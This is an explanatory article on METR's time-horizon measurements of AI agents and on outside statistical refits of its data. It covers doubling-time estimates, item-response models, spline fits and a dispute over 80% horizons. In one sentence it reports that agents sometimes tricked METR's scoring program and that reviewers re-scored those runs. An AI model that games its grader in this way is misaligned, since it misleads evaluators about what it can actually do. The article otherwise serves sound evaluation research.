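# Independent replications and reanalyses of METR's time-horizon measurements

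## What did METR measure, and what counts as an independent check?

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) is a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, mainly to judge whether they could become dangerous. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR plots the horizon of each leading system against the system's release date. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Forecasters use this growth rate; the AI Futures Project, for example, includes it in a model of when AI will automate programming. But METR assembled the tasks, collected the human times and ran the tests itself, so it matters a good deal whether anyone else finds the same rate.

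The method first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the details below come from METR's current revision of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

### From tasks to a horizon

The original task suite, TH1, holds 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST contributes 97 varied software tasks, RE-Bench contributes 7 machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, and SWAA contributes 66 very short software actions. For example, a person takes three seconds to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, and eight hours to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies. A program scores every task.

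METR then needs a human time for each task. For HCAST, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein granted that a competent person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but he thought METR would need many more attempts per task to use that evidence.

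For RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

These are newcomers' times. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to resolve a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and an experienced insider might finish it much faster.

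When a task has no usable human attempt, METR's researchers estimate the time from looser trial runs or from similar tasks. They did so for 21 of the 169 tasks in TH1 (the paper's two totals differ by one). TH1.1, the revised suite of January 2026, has 228 tasks and relies on estimates most for the longest ones, which are the tasks that separate the newest systems from one another. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26.

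METR then runs AI agents on the tasks. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. For the paper, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task; it now launches six runs. METR scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for and re-score runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.

For each agent METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

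log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so zero means a 50% chance of success. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the human time doubles, and α sets the curve's position along the time axis. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the 50% horizon, 2^(α/β).

An invented agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time measured in minutes, has a 50% horizon of 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On a 32-minute task, two doublings shorter, its log-odds of success are 4.2 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.2, a 77% chance. On a 512-minute task, two doublings longer, they are −1.2, a 23% chance. The agent's 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

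The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. According to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore hard to predict whether GPT-5 could do a particular task just from knowing that it takes people two hours.

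Designers of school and aptitude tests have long used similar curves, in what is called item response theory. They infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead sets a task's difficulty beforehand, based on how long it takes humans, so its method depends on human time being a fair proxy for how hard a task is for an AI.

### One trend, several doubling times

In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using the models that were at the frontier when they came out, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. Kwa and colleagues get 207 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), which is the source of the "seven months" that most people quote. Growth per year is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days, so horizons multiply by 3.4 a year, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.6.

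The interval comes from a bootstrap, which randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refits the line each time. A sample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which moves the line up but barely changes its slope. METR therefore trusts the slope more than any single horizon. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR about nine months after the paper came out, admitted to having no idea whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

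In January 2026 METR published doubling times for TH1 and TH1.1 side by side. The yearly factors here are simple arithmetic on its figures.

| Models released | TH1: doubling time | TH1: growth per year | TH1.1: doubling time | TH1.1: growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | ×3.6 | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | ×4.6 | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | ×10 | 89 days | ×17 |

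METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It reused their TH1 horizons to calculate the 196-day doubling time for TH1.1, so the agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it appears.

The estimated doubling time depends on the window of model release dates far more than the confidence interval suggests. If an outside group tested models released since 2024 on its own tasks and found a doubling time of 120 days, that would be much faster than the well-known figure of seven months but slower than METR's 89 days for the same period (×8 a year, compared with METR's ×17). Any outside figure therefore needs to be compared with METR's figure for the same window. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, splits the data in the same way and gives growth of about ×10 a year recently and about ×3 a year before 2024.

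The choice of tasks also affects METR's results. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks having a slightly different spread of difficulty. So if an outside group using different tasks finds a doubling time within a fifth of METR's, the gap is no larger than the one between METR's own two versions.

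The January table also predates a correction METR made in March. METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that it had made a mistake with regularization, a setting that restrains the fitted curves. Fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so a refit with the corrected code should show slightly slower growth than the table does.

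When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, the suite was running out of hard tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next large update on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now manage tasks of about one human work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days (×10 a year), falls between METR's January figures for 2023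 onward and 2024 onward. Because it is second-hand and comes from a changed set of tasks, the January table remains the better reference for checks on TH1 and TH1.1.

### What outsiders can get hold of

METR has published its analysis code and the data for both suites in a public repository. The data include the outcome of each run, one human time per task, and a flag for whether that time is measured or estimated. Anyone can use them to redo the curves and the trend line on a laptop.

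The release omits the individual human attempts on which each time is based. It also omits the content of most tasks, which METR withholds to keep AI developers from training on it, accidentally or deliberately. METR offers a small subset of HCAST on request.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a refit of the released data by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the released data. If stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Recent models' horizons depend on the hard tasks, so their estimates would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than the published one. Testing this requires knowing who attempted which tasks, and the post asks METR for that data.

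No outside group appears to have published a rerun of AI agents on METR's full task suite, or a full replication that also times new people on the same tasks. Most of the tasks are private, which is a larger obstacle than the workload. METR describes a full evaluation as around 1,000 runs and one to two weeks of work, which would not by itself rule out a rerun.

The closest thing to an independent check is a comparison METR ran itself. When it moved from Vivaria, its in-house testing software, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks under both. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 289 minutes to 270, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. All of these changes fall within METR's error bars, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. So the testing software can shift a model's time horizon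 by about a third even if nobody makes a mistake. The people, tasks and human completion times stayed the same, so the comparison didn't test them.

### Four grades of check

With a full rerun unavailable, people have checked METR in other ways, which differ in how much of METR's material they reuse.

The lightest check is to replot METR's numbers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a benchmark page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes the horizons directly from METR's analysis, so its agreement with METR's chart confirms nothing. (The page at one point loosely describes the score as the longest task a model can complete, but gives the correct definition under its methodology.) Replotting lets a reader try other date ranges or trend shapes, and it can show that a headline result depends on the starting year. But it keeps every error in the horizons themselves, so a replotted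 chart should not be counted as a second measurement.

Refitting starts a step earlier, from the run outcomes and human times. The analyst can change the shape of the success curve, the weights on the tasks or the treatment of uncertain human times, or replace METR's two-stage procedure with a joint statistical model that estimates the horizons and the trend together. This grade of check can catch programming errors and conclusions that depend on one modelling choice. METR's regularization mistake is a good example of what it can find. It cannot catch a biased set of tasks or a systematic error in the human times, because it uses the same tasks and times. Even ten refits that agree all depend on one dataset, so if the human times for the long tasks are wrong, all ten will probably be wrong in the same direction.

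Finding out whether METR's tasks are unusual requires applying its method to other tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does this for self-driving, computer use and other areas, but it isn't an independent test because METR chose the benchmarks and did the analysis. When outsiders apply the method to new tasks, they can show whether the horizon still grows exponentially, and at the same rate, with different tasks and analysts. The weakness of these checks is that the human times for the new tasks are often guesses. If the guesses are too short for easy tasks, weak early models look weaker than they were, and the doubling time comes out too short. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened in their own trial on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with guessed repair times, where the horizon doubled in about 70 days. A mismatch with METR in this kind of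 check may therefore reflect a real difference between kinds of work or inaccurate human times, and the doubling time alone isn't enough to tell which.

The remaining option is to compare the time-horizon trend with other measures of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for a change of pace across several metrics. This can reveal whether a speed-up is an artefact of one organisation's tasks, since a quirk of HCAST would not affect a mathematics score. It cannot confirm a specific doubling time, such as 89 days, because scores on other scales are not measured in minutes. Different measures can also share a bias. Epoch AI notes that the three metrics on which it finds acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models intensively.

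Records of real work might avoid that problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on internal research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with extrapolations of METR's chart and concludes that the extrapolations badly overstate what AI does in practice. He may well be right about practice, but OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's and their human times are estimates. The gap is therefore evidence about how far METR's trend applies to other work, and it can't show whether METR measured its own tasks correctly.

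## Do outsiders who refit METR's data get the same doubling rate?

Outsiders who refit METR's data get the same doubling rate as METR when the comparison covers the same years. The fullest outside refit is by Jonas Moss, a postdoc in statistics. In February 2026 he fitted a different kind of statistical model to METR's released TH1.1 results and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That is about 131 days, which matches METR's own figure for models released since 2023 but is much shorter than the well-known seven months.

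In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss also argues that the data cannot distinguish steady exponential growth from accelerating growth, and that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. His claim about growth has held up much better than his claim about 80% horizons.

### A model borrowed from exams

Moss uses the two-parameter logistic model, a form of item response theory that exam designers have relied on since the 1960s. Suppose 200 students each answer 50 maths questions. Their raw scores depend on which questions happened to be in the exam. The two-parameter model gets around this by giving every student an ability and every question a difficulty and a discrimination, and estimating all of them together from the right and wrong answers:

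log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

A question's difficulty is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of getting it right. Its discrimination is how sharply that chance changes with ability. For example, on a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a student of ability 1.5 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance, of getting it right, and a student of ability 0.5 has a 27% chance. If the discrimination were 0.2, their chances would be 52% and 48%, so an examiner would learn very little from their answers about which student was stronger.

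METR's success curve is already close to this. Rearranged, it reads β × (log₂ of the AI's horizon − log₂ of human time), so the horizon stands in for ability, human time for difficulty and the slope β for discrimination. But METR gives each AI its own slope, while Moss gives each task its own, as test designers do with questions. He also lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which METR's curve does not. Finally, he estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the trend in a single Bayesian model instead of METR's two stages. The model starts from a rough range for every unknown (the prior) and narrows it using the data.

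METR had not made these changes itself. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR said it had yet to explore task-specific slopes, a difficulty separate from human time and a fully Bayesian fit, and guessed that they would leave its results within the existing confidence intervals. Moss's refit supports that guess for the doubling time. However, he let AI coding assistants choose the priors and did not check how much other priors would change the answer, though he doubts it would be much with this amount of data.

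### Tasks of the same length vary a lot

An ability score means little by itself, so Moss ties the scale to human time. Each task's difficulty has a part that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random part of its own:

difficulty = a + κ · ln(human time) + the task's own deviation

The constant a fixes the zero point, and κ is the rate at which difficulty rises with log time. He can also use the formula to convert a deviation from average difficulty into a change in length. If a task is harder than average for its length by u, it is as hard for an AI as an average task e^(u/κ) times as long.

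Moss estimates that the deviations behind GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length have a standard deviation of 1.51, equivalent to a factor of about 4.7 in task length. A 30-minute task one standard deviation harder than average is therefore as hard for an AI as an ordinary task of about 2 hours 20 minutes, and one that much easier is like an ordinary six-minute task. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about a third of 30-minute tasks fall outside that range.

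Moss compared the fitted difficulties with human times and found that a straight line fit decently, but the scatter was much wider than he would have liked, and a cluster of the very shortest tasks was unexpectedly easy. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replace the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, but do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons.

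### Why the answer is 4.3 months and not seven

Moss similarly models each AI's ability as a smooth function of its release date plus a random deviation, since two AIs released on the same day can differ in ability. Because Moss's difficulty scale is logarithmic in time, the time horizon grows exponentially when ability rises linearly. This linear version of the model gives the 4.3-month doubling time.

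At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 6.9 each year, with an interval of 5.1 to 9.5. Moss's interval for the doubling time is therefore roughly 113 to 155 days, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 107 to 161 days for models released since 2023. Both intervals are wide, so it is partly luck that the central estimates agree to the day.

Moss's estimate is best compared with METR's figure for 2023 onward, because the oldest AI in the TH1.1 data is GPT-4 from March 2023. Moss's main fit therefore excludes the slow early growth included in METR's 196-day doubling time. That figure is above Moss's interval, and METR's 89-day doubling time for 2024 onward is below it. Moss's main fit is a single straight line through all the data since 2023, so it averages over any change of pace within those years.

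Moss's refit, like any refit, inherits any errors in METR's tasks and human times. But he changed the slopes, the treatment of difficulty and the way the trend is estimated all at once, and the doubling time stayed the same. METR's 131 days therefore doesn't seem to depend on its unusual statistical method. The choice of tasks probably matters more. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits the same kind of model to results from several benchmarks and gives a doubling time of about six months.

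### Four trends that fit the same past

Moss then replaced the straight line with other shapes. A quadratic trend lets ability growth speed up at a steady rate. A power-law trend can speed up or slow down, depending on an exponent fitted to the data. A saturating trend is an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling.

All four shapes fit about equally well. Moss estimated how well each would predict results left out of the fit, using a score called ELPD-LOO, and the scores were within about six points of one another. He also calculated their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual outcome, and all four were about 0.067. A perfect score is zero, and always guessing 50% gets 0.25.

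The trends diverge after the data end. Here are the dates when each trend's 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Moss uses 125 years because the AI Futures Project uses that figure in its forecasts of automated programming.

| Trend | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
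| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

On the linear trend, going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes 10.6 doublings. At 4.3 months each, that is about 45 months, close to the 46 in the table. The quadratic trend covers the same stretch in only 25 months. The two trends are ten months apart at the one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart at 125 years. Any date quoted for the longer horizon therefore depends on which trend is chosen, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

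The near tie among the four trend shapes is unsurprising. If the score leaves out one result at a time, as such scores usually do, the AI's many other results stay in the data and determine its estimated ability whatever the trend's shape. The trend is fitted to only one point per AI, and METR had re-estimated just 14 AIs when it released TH1.1. A better test would be to leave out all results from the newest AIs and check which curve best predicts them.

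Moss finds no support for growth that has been slowing steadily all along, because the fitted exponent of the power law favours acceleration. An S-curve remains possible because most of its slowdown could come later. He also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contain practically no information about it.

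Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, objected that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the data from those years badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data, and this time their scores were within about three points of one another. With the older AIs included, the data has a visible bend that none of the smooth curves follows well. The longer record therefore doesn't clearly favor any of the four shapes, none of which has a sharp bend.

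The doubling time reported for METR's November 2026 update, about 3.6 months, is just below the lower end of Moss's interval. This doesn't necessarily support the accelerating curves, because METR also changed the tasks for that update, which can shift the doubling time by itself, as it did in January.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon. Moss points out that an 80% chance of success can mean two things when tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. It could be the chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, which he calls "typical", or the average chance across tasks of that length, which he calls "marginal". He thinks the marginal chance is the one that matters in practice, and that seems right, because someone who gives an AI an hour-long task doesn't usually know whether its difficulty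 is average.

The two versions differ because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, which is log-odds of 1.39, and, for simplicity, every task has a discrimination of 1. On a task one standard deviation harder, the log-odds fall by 1.51 and the chance drops to 47%. On a task one standard deviation easier, the chance rises to 95%. The drop is 33 percentage points and the rise is only 15, so the average over the three tasks is 74%. To bring the average back up to 80%, the tasks have to be shorter. If the AI starts from a 50% chance instead, the other two chances are 18% and 82%, and the average stays at 50%. Moss's two versions therefore give the same 50% horizon, and the 4.3-month figure doesn't depend on which one is used.

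METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Moss's fit gives 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, so METR's figure is close to his typical-task horizon and about 19 times his random-task horizon. From gaps like this, he concluded that METR was reporting typical-task horizons and that its 80% figures overstated what AIs can do by roughly a factor of ten.

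Even if he were right, this would shift the level of the 80% trend without changing its slope. His two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which take about 20 months at his rate. So his linear trend reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones.

### What METR's statisticians replied

Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, because METR fits its curve to every run on every task. If the suite had ten one-hour tasks, and an AI always solved six and never solved the other four, the curve would be fitted to a 60% success rate at one hour, which is the average over random tasks. METR doesn't identify what an average-difficulty task of a given length is, so it can't calculate a typical-task horizon.

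Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR and so isn't fully independent, agreed. He thinks a model like Moss's, which gives each task its own difficulty, has to average over those difficulties afterwards, while METR's simpler model already includes the variation in the shape of its curve. That variation makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter.

Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's horizons typical. He didn't accept that they were random-task horizons either, because he could not see how a fit that never averages over task difficulties could capture them, and he suggested that METR's number might be something else entirely. I think Kwa and Barry have the better argument about the fitted curve. A logistic curve fitted to all the runs estimates average success at each length, as long as the true average has roughly that shape, a condition Barry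 included. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon by average success over tasks of a given length.

A method that assumes no particular curve can test more directly whether METR's curve badly misrepresents average success. In its March note, METR tried about a dozen alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, including a rolling average of success on tasks within a factor of two in length. The alternatives changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of two, mostly upwards, so METR's estimate doesn't appear to be overstated tenfold.

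Barry had also built a Bayesian model, using the older TH1 data, and calculated random-task horizons as Moss did. For recent AIs, Barry's 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter than METR's. Kwa took the last AI in the data to be Claude Opus 4.5, and read Moss's figures for it as about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random tasks, compared with METR's 42 minutes.

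### Can bad guesses about human time explain the gap?

Barry suspected the tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured. Suppose METR estimates that a task takes an hour when it really takes three. AIs will often fail it, and because Moss's model treats the hour as exact, it will attribute the failures to an unusually hard one-hour task. Enough errors like this widen the apparent spread of difficulty, which shortens the random-task horizon at 80%. To avoid this, Barry treated measured and estimated tasks separately and based his horizons on the measured ones. That choice also makes his figures somewhat higher than METR's to begin with, so the factor of two is not a clean correction either.

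The estimates are rough. Barry recalled hearing that, on tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. METR's later analysis found similar errors, with about 80% of estimates within a factor of four of the true time. If the errors follow the log-normal distribution METR fitted to them, about 70% of estimates would be within a factor of three, so the figure Barry heard may be a little low.

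Some arithmetic on the published numbers suggests that these errors can only be part of the explanation. If every human time in the suite were an estimate with errors of the size METR found, removing those errors would shrink Moss's spread from a factor of 4.7 to about 3.1. The real effect would be smaller, because METR has measured times for most tasks. METR also tried to remove the noise by adding more of it and extrapolating backwards, and most of its fits for Opus 4.6 then gave an 80% horizon 10–20% longer. METR warns that this correction is very uncertain, but it is also far smaller than a factor of ten.

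The spread in difficulty doesn't seem large enough to produce Moss's gap, which is a factor of 26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If an AI always solved tasks within its ability and always failed harder ones, it would solve 80% of tasks of a given length once its ability was 0.84 standard deviations above their average difficulty. With a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, the random-task horizon would be 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, times shorter than the typical one. The gap would be even smaller if the AI's chance of success fell gradually as difficulty rose.

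Something else in the model must be adding to the gap, plausibly the task-specific slopes. An AI's chance of success on a task with very low discrimination stays near 50% even when the AI is far more able than the task requires, so a few such tasks can hold the average below 80% until the tasks become very short. Barry noted that the average also has to account for variation in these slopes. Finding out whether that variation explains the rest of the gap would require examining the individual fitted slopes, and until someone does, the 48-second figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to take at face value.

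### Adding the missing error, and a bend in 2024

Moss had warned from the start that his intervals were too narrow because he treated the human times as known. He believed METR had released only one combined time per task, and one number says little about how much people's times vary. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, took up the problem in a reply to the post. He reported that individual human runs seem to be in METR's public repository after all, and he used them to add a layer to the model that treats each human time as uncertain. (If the runs also identify who made them, someone could test ErnestScribbler's suspicion that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.)

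Korenblit first looked at how people's times on the same task vary around their average. Moss had suggested the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the time until a part fails, but Korenblit found that it fits badly. On a log scale, the real times have a longer tail on the slow side because some people take far longer than the rest, but the Weibull's longer tail is always on the fast side. A Student-t distribution, which allows for extreme values, predicted the times best, scoring −1,097.5 against −1,164.9 for the log-normal and −1,219.3 for the Weibull (higher is better).

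For tasks with only an estimated time, Korenblit first assumed a typical error of 0.8 on the log scale. Barry's 60% remark implied an error of about 1.25, so Korenblit refitted the model with that value, and the results didn't change much. This is mildly reassuring about the doubling time, since the 50% trend seems to hold under quite different assumptions about how accurate the estimates are. Korenblit reported no 80% horizons, so the refit doesn't resolve the argument over them.

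Korenblit also tested for a change in the trend's slope, which bears more directly on the doubling rate. Moss had wanted to fit two straight lines with a bend around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but skipped it because the fits took so long to run. Korenblit ran it and found the bend in early 2024 instead. The slope went from 0.41 before the bend to 3.14 after it, nearly eight times as steep. When he weighted the bent and straight trends by how well they predict, the bent one got 64% of the weight. He called this a lean toward the bent trend rather than a clear win, because the two fit almost equally well.

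If the bend is real, the 4.3-month doubling time averages a slow period and a fast one, so it understates the recent pace. Korenblit didn't give units for his slopes. If they are natural-log units of human time per year, the doubling time fell from about 20 months to about 81 days, which is close to METR's 89 days for 2024 onward.

However, the slow stretch before the bend is probably based on very few AIs. On TH1.1, METR gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes, almost no growth in eight months. On the original TH1 tasks, the same versions had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. How sharp the bend looks may therefore depend on which of METR's two task suites the analyst fits.

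## Is a task that takes people longer steadily harder for AI?

A task that takes people longer is usually harder for AI, but the difficulty doesn't rise steadily. On METR's tasks, difficulty rises with human completion time up to about two minutes, barely changes between two and 30 minutes, and then rises again. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found this plateau by refitting METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos Preview.

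If difficulty barely changes between 3 and 30 minutes, an AI needs much less improvement to cross that plateau than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But METR usually shows horizons on a logarithmic scale, where both rises take up the same height, so readers naturally see them as equal gains.

Earlier refits assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. In *BRIDGE*, that line accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty among METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similarly close fit between log human time and AIs' average success rate, with an R² of about 0.8. A straight line can fit this well overall and still miss a plateau between two and 30 minutes, because that stretch covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings in METR's task range, which runs from one second to 30 hours.

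### One slope for every AI

METR's standard method gives each AI its own success curve with its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian start from a simpler version, in which all AIs share one slope:

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(human time), with the same β for every AI

Only α, the AI's ability, differs between AIs, so all the curves have the same shape, and a more able AI's curve sits further along the time axis. The 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI (a fifth when β = 0.6).

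Nguyen and Fithian took this formula from the March note on modelling assumptions, where METR (2026) found that it predicted unseen tasks better than the alternatives METR tried. They repeated the comparison with METR's standard method, and the shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures. They therefore used it as the baseline for their own models, since it was stronger than the method behind METR's chart.

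### Replacing the straight line with a curve

Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 changes one part of the baseline. It replaces log human time with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂(human time))

The curve is a monotone spline, made of smoothly joined pieces, which can bend or flatten but never turn downwards. Nguyen and Fithian fix its two ends at the log times of the shortest and longest tasks, because otherwise they could stretch f, shrink β and get the same predictions. The data determine the shape in between. If difficulty rose steadily with log human time, f would be a straight line and Model 1 would be identical to the baseline.

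METR had already tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each AI, and these did not beat the shared-slope formula. In its January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) said that one reason to stay with simple curves was that the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Model 1 avoids this problem by fitting one spline for all 26 AIs, so every AI's results help determine the spline's shape. The shared spline also has a clear meaning, because it converts human time into difficulty for AIs in general.

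To find an AI's 50% horizon, Nguyen and Fithian look for the human time at which f equals α/β.

### Tasks that differ and runs that agree

Model 1 still treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Model 2 drops that assumption and gives each task a latent difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂(human time)) + the family's deviation + the task's own deviation

A family is a group of similar tasks. In one of METR's families, for example, the tasks are to build crossword puzzles of different sizes. If AIs find crosswords unusually hard, every task in that family will be harder than expected for its length. METR deals with this by giving tasks from large families less weight, while Model 2 estimates how much the tasks in a family have in common.

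In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But Moss gave each task its own slope and kept the straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian do neither. Model 2 calculates an AI's success rate at a given length by averaging over the range of difficulties that a new task from a new family might have. Moss argued that this random-task average was the useful one.

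Model 2 also allows for agreement between repeated runs. METR runs each AI several times on each task, and the baseline treats those runs as independent, with a chance of success that depends only on the AI and the task's length. An AI with a 50% chance on a task would then get the same result in all six runs only 3% of the time. Agreement is much more common on easy and very hard tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian calculate that under the baseline about 60% of all sets of runs should be unanimous, whereas 83% actually are.

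Some of the extra agreement arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an AI tends to fail every run on an unusually hard one. Nguyen and Fithian think ability and difficulty don't fully explain the agreement. For example, an AI might know the software library that a task uses and succeed every time, even though stronger AIs fail. Model 2 therefore includes a correlation between an AI's runs on the same task. This reduces the weight of AI-task pairs with many runs, because a sixth run that agrees with the other five adds little information.

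### Do the new models predict better?

A flexible curve always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line does. Nguyen and Fithian therefore test the models on tasks left out of the fit. They split METR's 79 task families into five groups, fit each model to four groups, predict the results in the fifth, and repeat until every group has been left out once. They keep families whole because a model fitted to results on a five-by-five crossword would have an unfair advantage in predicting results on a three-by-three one.

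They judge the predictions with four scores. Two, the Brier score and the log score, measure how accurate the predicted chances of success are, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

The other two scores assess the horizons directly, one at 50% and one at 80%. Suppose a model puts an AI's 80% horizon at one hour. Each failure on a shorter task then adds a penalty of 0.8 to the model's score, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. Extending the horizon past a task on which the AI has a success rate of p adds an average penalty of 0.8 × (1 − p) and removes one of 0.2 × p. The two are equal when p is 80%, so a horizon that is too long or too short can't lower the model's average score. For the 50% horizon, both penalties are 0.5. Nguyen and Fithian average each score over nearby levels, such as 75% to 85%, to reduce noise.

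They calculate each of the four scores with three sets of weights. One counts every task equally, one counts every family equally, and one is METR's compromise between them. Both new models have better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 resulting metrics.

This is less impressive than 12 separate wins would be, because a model that does well on one metric is likely to do well on the others. All the metrics use the same runs, and they overlap mathematically because the Brier score is a weighted sum of horizon scores at every level from 0% to 100%.

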